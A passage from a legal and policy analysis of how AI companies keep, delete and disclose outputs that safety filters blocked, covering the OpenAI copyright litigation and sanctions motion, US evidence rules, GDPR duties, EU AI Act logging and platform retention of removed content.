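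These logs contain answers that users received before the filter existed, though they are the easiest logs to mistake for a store of blocked outputs. Suppose an expert runs the current filter over them and it flags 880 answers, or 10 per million. Then 880 people may have read newspaper text without paying for it, though someone would still need to check for false positives. If the filter instead blocked 880 drafts next month, an analyst's spreadsheet might look identical, but no user would have received them.

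The older logs are better evidence for the publishers than blocked drafts would be, because they can show both what the model tended to write and what reached the public. They can also help measure the filter's effect. If reproduced text appeared in 10 of every million old conversations and 1 of every million later ones, the filter might have removed 90% of it. But it might have removed much less, because OpenAI's models and users' questions also changed in the meantime. OpenAI would need replay to separate these causes.

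The publishers add that the older collections have no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up current articles on the web, so they can't be used to measure how often it copied from those articles.

A filter also weakens a common argument against producing logs. OpenAI told the court that it had no practical way to identify the conversations containing the publishers' work. A company whose filter records the category and time of each block has already done some of the sorting needed to find relevant conversations.

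### The sanctions motion

Monaco testified again in April 2026. On July 9 the publishers filed a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that his new testimony contradicted two years of statements about what OpenAI could search. MTSU's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI* quotes one of their lawyers, Steven Lieberman, accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the accusation.

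OpenAI replied in August. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and pointed to the millions of dollars it had spent on producing records. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practice.

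The table separates the court's own findings and remarks from what each side argues.

| Issue | The court | The publishers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco's first deposition | Poorly prepared witness; objections impeded the questioning | Part of a long effort to hide what OpenAI could search | Preparation only has to be reasonable and in good faith |
| First version of the 20 million logs | "Unusable", according to Wang at a hearing | Deliberate obstruction | Redactions were "intentionally robust" |
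| Deletions after the May 2025 order | No finding, though Wang called compliance an "ongoing issue" | OpenAI went on deleting, including conversations chosen for the sample | The publishers have mischaracterised events |
| Ability to search the logs | No finding | OpenAI had already built search tools and used them | Project Giraffe's tests answered a different question |

The publishers say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. But the compressed records still exist, and OpenAI retrieved and decompressed 20 million of them for the sample. Rule 37(e) covers information that nobody can restore or replace, so it fits the deleted conversations much better than the compressed ones.

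They also say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the sample. It replaced more than a million conversations, or 5%, because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, these make up slightly under 9% of the sample and are fewer than the "over two million" replacements mentioned elsewhere in the motion.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. They also want the court to treat it as proven that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, tell the jury so, and make OpenAI pay their costs.

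OpenAI's defence now depends on the sample. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates.

Replacing the deleted conversations probably didn't, by itself, hide a high rate of word-for-word copying in the kinds of chats sampled. If the missing 5% were ten times as likely as the others to contain copied text, restoring them would raise the count from 24 to about 35. They would have to be roughly 2,000 times as likely for the count to reach 2,400. But a low rate can still mean many copies, since 1.2 per million comes to 12,000 in ten billion conversations. The count also leaves out any articles that the filter stopped.

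Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting in early November for a ruling on the main copyright questions. Coverage of the case up to then mentions no decision on the sanctions motion.

### What a blocked draft could prove

The OpenAI case is about delivered answers. Suppressed outputs would have different uses, most obviously showing that a company knew about a risk. If the pharmacy had kept its March draft, the family could argue that the pharmacy should have known by April that its assistant gave dangerous advice about warfarin. US courts often admit earlier incidents for this purpose if they are similar enough, and they tend to require less similarity when the question is whether the company had warning. The March draft is almost word for word the same as the April advice.

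The pharmacy would answer that no person had read the stored output. It would argue that a filter's verdict in a database isn't the same as a manager's knowledge, and that a company with 6,799 blocks, most of them false positives, can't be expected to treat each as a warning. This defense gets weaker as blocks accumulate, because a jury might reasonably ask why nobody had looked into 900 failed leaflet checks in a month.

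The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* make a similar argument using flagged outputs instead of blocked ones. They sued in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide, alleging that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

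The alleged flags are powerful evidence because nothing stopped the conversations. If the system had blocked those answers, the same scores would have supported OpenAI's defence. The flags also suggest that a company can't avoid this kind of evidence by deleting the text and keeping only the scores, because a score of 90% on a given date is itself a warning. Deleting the text might even hurt the company if the text would have shown that the score was wrong.

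In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics that Claude reproduced. They argued that Anthropic would not have built guardrails against lyrics unless it knew users were asking for them. In October 2025 Judge Eumi Lee allowed their claims about users' infringement to go forward. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so she did not find that Anthropic knew. Companies still have reason to dislike having a safeguard used as evidence that they knew about the problem it addresses.

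Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives companies partial protection. A plaintiff can't use a safety measure that a company took after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. If the pharmacy tightens its filter in May, the family can't use the change as proof that the pharmacy was at fault in April. They can use it to show that a better filter was feasible, if the pharmacy disputes that. The rule doesn't cover a filter that was already running in March, before the injury.

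A block can also be direct evidence that a safeguard was feasible. If the pharmacy's website caught the warfarin mistake and its telephone assistant ran without the same check, the family would have a working example of what the pharmacy could have done. They would need to show that the check would also have worked on the telephone, since a two-second delay that is acceptable in a typed answer might be too long in a spoken one.

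Companies may want the drafts for their own defence. In the earlier example, the filter caught 38 of 40 wrong answers about warfarin. If the pharmacy could produce all 38, it would have good evidence that it took care. The family could use the same drafts to argue that nobody should have let this model answer questions about medicines. The pharmacy couldn't show the jury only the favourable ones, because a party that withholds relevant records generally can't rely on them later.

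Random samples are useful evidence because they are harder to select in one side's favour. In May 2025 the court in *Concord* ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million prompts and answers. But if a company strengthens its guardrails after the first complaint, a later sample will understate how often its model previously delivered the kind of output they now block.

The side that uses a draft as evidence has to show that it is genuine. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person compare the hashes of a copy and the original and certify that the two match, without appearing in court. A pharmacy that had hashed its drafts when it blocked them could use this procedure.

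### When nobody saw the output

An injury claim requires an actual injury. The March draft reached nobody, so the customer who asked the question that day has no claim over it, however frightening its contents.

Defamation law similarly requires *publication*, meaning that the statement reached someone other than the person it describes. If a model writes that a named dentist was convicted of fraud and a filter blocks the sentence, nobody has received the accusation. Storing the sentence complicates this, because if five reviewers read it, a lawyer might argue that the company has published it to them. US states differ on whether messages within a company count as publication, and even where they do, a company usually has some protection for communications its staff need for their work.

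Copyright is the hardest case, because making a copy can infringe even if nobody reads it. Under US law, a copy counts only if it lasts for more than a "transitory" period. In a 2008 case about Cablevision's remote video recorder, the federal appeals court that covers New York held that data sitting in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds didn't qualify. A draft that a filter deletes within a second might therefore not count as a copy, but saving it for two years would remove that defence. The company would have a decent argument that keeping the draft for safety or litigation is fair use, but a lawyer advising on whether to store blocked newspaper articles would probably mention the risk.

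### Demands from regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may not have to wait for an injury, because it can act against unfair practices that are likely to cause substantial harm and against companies that mislead consumers. Suppose a provider advertises that its assistant never gives dangerous medical advice. A thousand blocked drafts would contradict that claim if the company's own tests showed that its filter missed one in twenty dangerous drafts, but not if the filter caught them all.

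CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A request about safeguards could easily include records of what the safeguards blocked, but the reports don't specifically mention suppressed outputs.

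On January 8, 2026, after the chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real women and children on X, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The Commission opened a formal investigation later that month. Such an order stops a company from destroying records on its ordinary schedule while officials decide what to ask for, but it doesn't give the Commission a copy of them.

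Much of the harm in the Grok case came from images that people posted and others saw. The Gambia's request to Facebook likewise concerned posts that had been public before the company removed them. A record of blocked images would also show what X's filters could stop. If the filters began blocking thousands of requests for such images in mid-January, investigators could ask why they hadn't done so in December.

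Regulators get broader and earlier access than most private parties. They also have to read what they receive, so an agency would do better to ask for the filter's settings, monthly counts and a random sample of drafts than for every blocked output.

### Does the risk of a lawsuit reward deletion?

OpenAI kept conversations and had to hand over 20 million of them, then 88 million more. A company lawyer reading about these cases could conclude that a company should keep no conversations, so that it has none to hand over. The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) warns businesses about the risk of "expansive preservation demands".

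This reasoning is mostly correct when no dispute is foreseeable. Rule 37(e) doesn't punish a company for choosing a short retention period in good faith, and deleting the March draft didn't hurt the pharmacy in court. But the deletion did take away the pharmacy's chance to notice the problem before April, and the resulting harm fell mainly on the customer's father.

The position changes once the company expects a lawsuit. Google let employees' internal chats disappear after 24 hours unless they turned the history on, and continued to do so after Epic Games sued it over its app store. In 2023 Judge James Donato told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. The jury found against Google, but it also heard weeks of other evidence, so nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed. A year later, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same practice in the government's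 search case but declined to impose sanctions, so a penalty is far from certain.

Large AI companies nearly always face lawsuits, so they may have a duty to preserve several kinds of output at once. A provider facing claims about copied text, suicides and bad medical advice can't safely delete blocked drafts on those subjects, even if it could have done so three years ago. A new deployer with no lawsuits has much more freedom to delete, so the incentive to keep less is probably strongest among the smaller companies that are also least likely to study their drafts.

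Companies have asked courts for a general privilege covering their own safety reviews, arguing that disclosure discourages them from looking for problems. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured sailor sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and the federal appeals court for the western states ordered the company to produce them. The court reasoned that even without a privilege, companies have many reasons to hold routine safety reviews, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow. This reasoning seems right for a cruise line, which can see its sailors getting hurt, but it is less convincing for blocked outputs. A blocked output causes no accident, so a company that never reviews its blocked outputs may go a long time without noticing the problems it is missing.

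Sending the review through lawyers helps only a little, because legal privilege can protect a lawyer's memo assessing the March draft but not the draft itself.

### Protected reports in aviation and medicine

Two industries have dealt with the same problem by giving some safety records legal protection. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use the reports to penalise pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who accidentally enters the wrong airspace and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns about the flight from radar.

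The protection covers the pilot's report, but the FAA can still use its own radar records. Under a separate rule for cockpit voice recordings, a party to a lawsuit can obtain parts that investigators haven't published only if a judge listens first and decides that a fair trial requires them. The judge must then limit who else hears them. This rule would suit suppressed outputs quite well, because the family's lawyers could get the March draft while attack code from the same store stayed out of the public file.

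American hospitals and pharmacies have had a comparable system since the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Courts generally can't force them to disclose error reports they prepare for an approved patient safety organisation. The patient's original medical record isn't protected, so a hospital can't withhold a chart by attaching it to a report.

One objection is that companies will put everything embarrassing into the protected category. The Illinois agency that licenses pharmacists demanded Walgreens' reports of medication errors involving three of the company's pharmacists. Walgreens had sent the reports to a patient safety organisation, and in 2012 an Illinois court ruled that the agency couldn't have them. The pharmacists may have done nothing seriously wrong, but the agency couldn't use the reports to find out.

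In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ordered a hospital to give the family of a badly injured patient its reports about earlier incidents. The hospital had withheld the reports because it kept them in its patient safety system. The court ruled against the hospital because Florida law already required it to make such reports and gave patients a right to see them.

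A protected reporting system for AI near misses would need to settle which records can be used in court before companies began filing reports. The most sensible rule is probably to treat the original records separately from later analysis, as medicine does with patient charts and error reports. A pharmacy could write candidly to an independent body about why its assistant kept making mistakes about warfarin, and keep that analysis out of court. The blocked draft, the filter's score and the timestamp would remain ordinary records. A patient's family could demand them, and the pharmacy would have to stop deleting them once it expected the family to sue.

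## Data protection law on keeping and deleting outputs

European data protection law can penalise a company for keeping records too long, while US evidence rules can penalise it for deleting them too soon. The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to organisations in the EU and to many outside it that serve people there. It has no specific rule on blocked AI answers, so companies have to apply its general rules.

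Suppose an employer in Dublin uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. One applicant, Anna Weber, has a two-year gap in her CV because she was looking after her mother. The tool writes, "The two-year gap in her CV suggests depression." A filter blocks this, and the tool writes a second assessment that doesn't mention her health.

### When a draft is personal data

Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable living person. The blocked sentence is personal data even though it is false and nobody has read it. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts.

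In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of his own children and had included correct details about his family and home town. If a filter had blocked that answer and OpenAI had kept a copy, the company would still have held a false accusation against a named person.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have mistakes corrected. The court in *Nowak* said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the record. An exam candidate can't correct his wrong answers afterwards, because the paper is there to show what he knew. Similarly, "the tool wrote that Weber seemed depressed" is an accurate record of what the tool did, so these rules don't require the company to correct or delete the draft. The claim would become inaccurate if somebody copied it into her application file as a fact.

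A draft can also contain information that the model has inferred about the user. For example, if a user asks for low-potassium recipes, the model might write "since you have kidney disease", even though the user never mentioned it. Participants at a privacy workshop pointed out that inferred information can be more sensitive than the data it came from. OpenAI (2026) published their views without endorsing them.

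Some drafts contain little or no personal data. The attack code in the opening example contains no information about the user who asked for it, although an entry linking that code to the user's account does. In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie* (2014), the court similarly held that the facts about an immigrant in an official's memo were the immigrant's personal data, but the official's legal analysis was not.

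The duties fall mainly on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For Weber's application, this is the employer. If the tool's provider keeps the blocked draft for its own safety research, it will probably be a controller for that use and need its own justification.

### Applying the GDPR step by step

*Purpose limitation* requires the company to decide on a specific purpose before it collects the data. "To find out why the tool speculates about applicants' health" is specific enough, but "to improve our services" probably isn't.

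*Data minimisation* means using no more data than the purpose requires. To investigate the sentence about depression, reviewers need the draft, the employment dates on the CV, and the model and filter versions. They don't need Weber's address or her references.

Under the GDPR's *storage limitation* principle, a company must delete or anonymise records once it no longer needs them in identifiable form for their purpose. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days. If reviewers read new drafts every two weeks, a company can easily defend keeping them for 30 days. To keep them for two years, it would need another reason, such as looking for attacks that unfold slowly.

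The company also needs a *lawful basis*, one of six grounds for using personal data. Consent is hard to rely on because applicants may feel unable to refuse an employer and can withdraw consent later. The most likely ground is *legitimate interests*, which requires the company to weigh its reasons for using the data against the effect on the person.

Information about health, sexual orientation, religion and a few other subjects is *special category* data, which a company can't use unless an additional exception applies. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that this rule applies even if the information is false or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. The false statement that Weber has depression therefore gets the same protection as a real diagnosis.

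### One blocked answer about self-harm

Suppose a 19-year-old in Germany tells a chatbot that she has stopped taking her antidepressants and asks about ways to hurt herself. The model starts to describe one. A filter blocks the draft, and she sees a crisis line number instead. The company wants to keep her messages, the draft and the filter's score for 60 days so that reviewers can work out why the model answered.

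To rely on legitimate interests, the company first needs a real and lawful interest. Preventing its model from giving such answers clearly is one.

It then has to show that it needs this data. Reviewers can't tell from a score of 0.94 whether the model described a method or only mentioned that methods exist. Invented prompts might not reproduce whatever in this conversation led the model to answer. The reviewers therefore need the draft and the messages before it, but not her name, her email address or last month's conversations.

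Finally, the company weighs its interest against hers. She was in a crisis, she wrote about her mental health, and she probably wouldn't expect strangers to read an answer she never saw. A leak could hurt her badly. But the review could protect people in the same position, only a few trained reviewers would see the record, and the company would delete it after 60 days. With these limits, the company would probably pass the test. It would probably fail if it kept the record for five years or let any engineer open it. She can also object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

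Passing this test isn't enough, because the record concerns her health and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions for special categories. The available exceptions fit badly:

- She could give explicit consent, but the middle of a crisis is a terrible time to ask. The company could ask when people sign up, but would have to accept a refusal.
- The exception for vital interests covers saving someone's life when that person can't consent. It might justify calling an ambulance, but not repairing a model.
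- Exceptions for substantial public interest and scientific research generally need a basis in EU or national law. The UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, has a condition for safeguarding children and adults at risk. Laws in EU countries differ.

A company in the EU that relied only on legitimate interests to keep identifiable self-harm drafts would have a weak legal case. Ordinary conversation logs have the same problem, because users often discuss their health in them.

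*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the EU AI Act to let companies use special-category data to detect and correct certain biases when no other data would suffice. The company must limit access to the data, replace names with codes where possible, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It could use this rule to check whether its filter misses more cries for help from one ethnic group than from others, but not to find out why the model describes methods of self-harm to everybody. It also couldn't give the records to an outside auditor, because the rule prohibits access by other parties.

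### Reusing the record for training

A company that collected a draft for safety review and now wants to train on it must assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The factors the GDPR lists include the connection between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards.

Training the filter to recognise similar drafts is close to the original purpose, much closer than training the next chatbot on the young woman's messages. That chatbot might repeat parts of her messages to somebody else, and removing one conversation from a trained model is harder than deleting a file. The company still needs an exception for health data in both cases. Writing new examples of the same failure, using none of her words, would be safer where possible.

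The law may become more permissive. On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed on their negotiating position for a package of changes to the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would let companies rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop or operate an AI system. Many providers already use this legal basis for training, but whether it applies is disputed. Because the article would also cover operation, it could help a company that keeps blocked drafts for safety review.

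The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the change would create "massive loopholes for AI". None of it is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

*AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a conference presentation, outlines a proposed exemption in the wider package for "residual" special-category data in AI development and operation. "Residual" suggests sensitive details that remain in a large collection despite efforts to keep them out. The exemption could help a company whose training data contains a few stray diagnoses, but it would be hard to apply to a store created to hold conversations about self-harm.

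### Can a user demand an answer that nobody showed them?

In principle, a user can obtain a copy of the AI's original answer if it contains personal data about them and the company still has it. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their data, including data they have never seen. Weber could ask for the sentence about depression, and she might have good reason to, since she may suspect that the first draft affected her ranking.

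A person who requests a copy of their data doesn't have to give a reason. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a patient could have a first copy of his dental records free of charge even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. If the warfarin case had happened in Europe, the father could have used an access request to obtain evidence cheaply.

The father's request might not succeed, though, because the customer's question refers only to "my father", and the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect more information just to identify somebody. Participants in OpenAI's workshop considered identification the core difficulty with access and deletion requests, since a company first has to work out whose data it has. The father could help by giving the pharmacy his child's account name and the date.

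A company can also withhold material to protect other people's rights, including trade secrets. For example, it might leave out a filter's exact settings, but it couldn't refuse the whole request because of them.

The self-harm draft is harder, because the person it could endanger is the one asking for it. The exception in Article 15 protects other people, but national laws can add restrictions to protect the person making the request. UK law, for example, lets organisations withhold health data if disclosing it would be likely to cause serious harm. A sensible response would give her everything the draft said about her and leave out the self-harm method, which is arguably not information about her.

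The right of access doesn't oblige companies to keep drafts in case somebody asks for them. If a company deletes a draft on day 30 and the request arrives on day 31, it has no draft to hand over. If the request arrives on day 29, the company should pause the deletion, because it normally has a month to reply and the draft would otherwise be deleted during that time.

### Erasure and its exceptions

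People can ask a company to erase their data if the company no longer needs it, if they successfully object, or if the company never had a right to it. The employer would have trouble refusing such a request from Weber once its reviewers had finished with her draft.

An attacker may have the most to gain from erasure. For example, someone who has spent a week trying to get attack code out of a model could ask the provider to delete the blocked drafts. The provider can refuse while it still needs the drafts to detect or investigate misuse, but it should be able to explain why it needs those particular records.

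The right to deletion also has an exception for legal claims. After the family's complaint on April 15, a European pharmacy could keep the warfarin conversation to defend itself, even if the customer asked for it to be deleted. The customer could ask the pharmacy to restrict the record, which would let the pharmacy use it for the dispute but not, for instance, to train a model. The exception probably wouldn't cover keeping every blocked draft for years just because one might lead to a lawsuit.

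A company can also refuse to erase data that EU or national law requires it to keep. A US court order, such as the one that overrode OpenAI's deletion schedule, isn't such a requirement by itself, though the exception for legal claims might apply.

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

The AI Act requires record-keeping only for high-risk systems. These include the tool that ranked Weber, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk.

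Article 12 requires these systems to be able to automatically record events that help to identify risks, monitor the systems after release and check how they operate (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires deployers to do the same with the logs they control (European Commission, *Article 26*). *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes Article 19's six-month minimum in a tool for finding gaps in compliance.

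None of these articles mentions outputs that a filter blocked or a system replaced. The articles arguably still cover Weber's draft, because a recruitment tool that invents a mental illness presents a risk to applicants' rights, and the block is the event that reveals it. aai-institute's developer guide *Record-keeping* interprets Article 12 as covering how to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour.

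A log can record an event without including its full text. An entry showing that version 4 of the filter blocked an assessment for "health speculation" at 10:14 would probably satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act. The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the input data that led to a match, but needn't include inputs that matched nobody. The article has no similar requirement to log the text of blocked drafts.

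Some experts want logs to record more than the Act's wording specifies. Driouich and colleagues include the output and any risk flags in their own list of mandatory fields. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and errors is insufficient where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In Weber's case, the log would also need to record whether a recruiter noticed the block and how they responded.

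The six-month rule applies to whatever the system automatically logs. If the recruitment tool writes blocked drafts into its log, the employer may have to keep them for six months. If it logs only the block, the employer can delete the draft the same day. A company can therefore avoid the longer period for drafts by designing the log to leave them out.

The employer may also have no draft to keep. If it built the tool on another company's model and that company's own classifier stopped the sentence, the employer might receive only a category. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) found that companies in this position can struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. The provider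 of a recruitment tool could use that agreement to ask for blocked drafts.

No company has to follow these logging rules yet. They were due to take effect for uses such as recruitment in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The amendments did not change the wording of the three logging articles, but the European Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own laws give equal protection. The new requirements generally don't apply to a tool that is on the market before the deadline until its design changes significantly, so Weber's employer might have no duty to keep logs even in 2028.

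### When the six months conflict with deletion

Suppose it is 2028, the rules apply to the tool, and Weber asks the employer to erase the blocked sentence after two months. The employer could refuse because the AI Act obliges it to keep the log for at least six months. But Article 26 sets that minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other laws, particularly data protection law, so the employer would be relying on a duty that data protection law may override. *EU digital laws mapping the interplays EU AI Act* warns that such logs can make it harder for people to exercise their rights to access, erasure and objection.

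The European Commission and the EU's data protection authorities have been writing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a final version could be ready by the end of the year.

Companies can avoid most of the conflict by keeping a record of the event after deleting the text. The employer could keep the time, category, versions and a random reference number for six months, but delete the sentence about depression once its reviewers have finished. In the fifth month, an auditor could still count how often the tool's outputs included speculation about health, but couldn't read the text about Weber.

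Another 2026 amendment gives providers a reason to keep proof that their filters work. It bans AI systems that foreseeably produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Storing blocked images as evidence would intrude on the people they depict, and possessing any that showed a child could be a crime. Counts, test results and filter versions would be much safer evidence.

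### American rules

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store messages for the public may disclose them. It doesn't set a retention period for AI conversations or stop a provider from reading data on its own systems. It is unclear whether a blocked draft counts as a communication, since the service never sent it to anyone. Investigators seeking a warrant or court order can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request.

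State laws are closer to the European ones. California lets consumers ask larger businesses what information the businesses hold about them, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences a business generated internally. A Californian could therefore probably ask for a stored draft that mentions their kidney disease, even though they never saw the draft.

The right to delete is weaker. It covers information the business collected from the consumer, which may not include what the model inferred. It also has exceptions for security and for finding and repairing errors, and a company that kept blocked drafts to fix its filter would probably rely on them. In Europe, the same company would have to justify keeping the drafts case by case.

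### How well de-identification works

The GDPR no longer applies to a draft once nobody can reasonably connect it to a person. A company that could make its drafts this anonymous would solve most of the problems above, including the one with health data.

OpenAI offers a free model called Privacy Filter that finds personal details in text and masks them. On a corrected version of a standard test, it found 98.08% of the details, and 96.79% of what it masked really was personal. Suppose each of the 6,799 blocked outputs in the earlier example contains five personal details and the tool misses them independently. The chance that it misses at least one detail in a given draft is

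1 − 0.9808⁵ ≈ 0.09

so about 630 drafts would still contain a name, a phone number or something similar. The tool could do worse on unusual text. In one specialised field, its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 54% before OpenAI trained it on examples from that field and 96% afterwards.

The tool also looks for only eight kinds of detail, such as names, addresses, dates and account numbers. It would probably not mask "the only vet on the island, who had a kidney transplant last spring", though it might mask "last spring" as a date. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

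AI models have made it much easier to identify people from clues like these. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined interviews about AI that Anthropic had published without participants' names. Using widely available models with web search, she linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific publications, and in some cases to one person. Scientists who describe their published work give unusually good clues, so the rate for ordinary users would probably be lower.

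Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested larger collections in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. In one test, they tried to match accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. Across the tests, when the system was set so that 90% of its proposed matches were right, the AI methods found up to 68% of the correct matches, while the best older method found almost none.

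These methods used much more text per person than a single blocked draft contains. The risk rises when a company stores all the drafts from one account together, but it has to do that to notice somebody trying 300 variations of the same attack. Replacing the account name with a code (*pseudonymisation*) doesn't remove this risk, because the clues are in the text.

The same record can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded comments were not necessarily personal data for a consultancy that couldn't identify who wrote them, even though they were personal data for the body that held the key. An outside auditor might receive coded drafts that aren't personal data in its hands under the GDPR, but it would have to consider how easily an AI model could identify the people in them. White reports in *EU member states finalize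 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments' position on the GDPR would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation.

### Comparing the safeguards

Since de-identification is unreliable, companies also need other ways to limit the harm that a stored draft can do.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What risk remains | What an investigator loses |
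|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention period | Thefts and misuse after the deletion date | Full exposure until then | Drafts from before a late complaint |
| Separate storage with few readers | Curious staff and accidental reuse for training | A thief who gets in finds the most sensitive material in one place | Little, if a reference number links the draft to the main log |
| Encryption | Stolen disks and copies | Anyone with the key can read everything | Nothing, unless the key is lost |
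| Scores without text | Exposure of the person's own words | The score may itself be sensitive | Any chance to check whether the filter was right |

Separate storage is probably the most worthwhile measure, because it hardly hinders investigators. It also makes it easier to keep drafts for a shorter time than the log. If a company encrypts each month's drafts with their own key, it can delete them by destroying the key, which makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. But encryption doesn't make the data anonymous while anyone, whether the provider or a customer, still holds the key.

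A score such as "Self-harm, 0.94" stored next to an account name is probably special-category data, even if the company keeps none of the conversation, because it suggests something about that person's mental health. A company that wants to keep scores for years should therefore remove the link to the account or store only monthly totals.

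## How online platforms keep the content they remove

Online platforms had to choose between keeping and deleting blocked content before AI companies did. They remove or restrict millions of posts a day, and for a few kinds of post the law already specifies whether they must keep a copy.

Suppose Rana, a Syrian refugee in Berlin, posts a video of armed men executing prisoners. Her brother filmed it, and she wants people to know about the crime. The platform's filter wrongly classifies the video as the killers' propaganda and removes it. The rule that applied to the removal largely determines whether anyone can still watch the video a year later.

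### Terrorist content

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) lets national authorities order a platform to take down terrorist content within an hour. If a platform has a recurring problem with such content, an authority can also require it to take its own measures, which may include filters. Article 6 requires the platform to keep whatever it removes in either way for six months, along with related data that the removal would otherwise destroy, such as the uploader's identity, login times and internet address.

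The platform may use the copy only to handle complaints and legal challenges to the removal, or to prevent, investigate or prosecute terrorist offences. It must store the copy securely and make sure that nobody uses it for anything else.

Rana would need the first of these. The regulation doesn't treat material as terrorist content if people share it for journalism, research or countering terrorism, so the filter made a mistake. If her complaint succeeds, the platform can restore the video only if it has kept a copy.

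An authority or court can extend the six months only while a legal challenge to the removal is ongoing. Police who want the video for a long investigation have to obtain their own copy before the period ends. The duty to keep the video might not apply if the platform removed it under its ordinary rule against graphic violence, because Article 6 mentions only removal orders and the measures the regulation requires.

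According to FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, the European Commission was due to evaluate the regulation in 2026, including its effect on data protection and how well its safeguards work.

### Child abuse images

In the United States, a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The company must then keep the contents of the report for one year. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended this period from 90 days. A company may keep the material longer, but only to prevent online child sexual exploitation or reduce its spread. It must store the material in line with the latest cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

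The rules are stricter for outside firms that store such images for NCMEC. They must give access to as few employees as possible, encrypt the images, and have an independent auditor check their security every year. In return, nobody can sue or prosecute them over this work unless they were negligent or worse. This approach seems sensible for any material that is dangerous to hold, because without this protection, a firm that might face charges for possessing the images would have a strong reason to delete them.

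OpenAI's zero-data-retention promise makes an exception for child abuse images because of this law. The law may also be the only rule discussed here that could require an AI company to keep a suppressed output, if an image model produced such an image and the company reported it.

### Germany's ten-week rule

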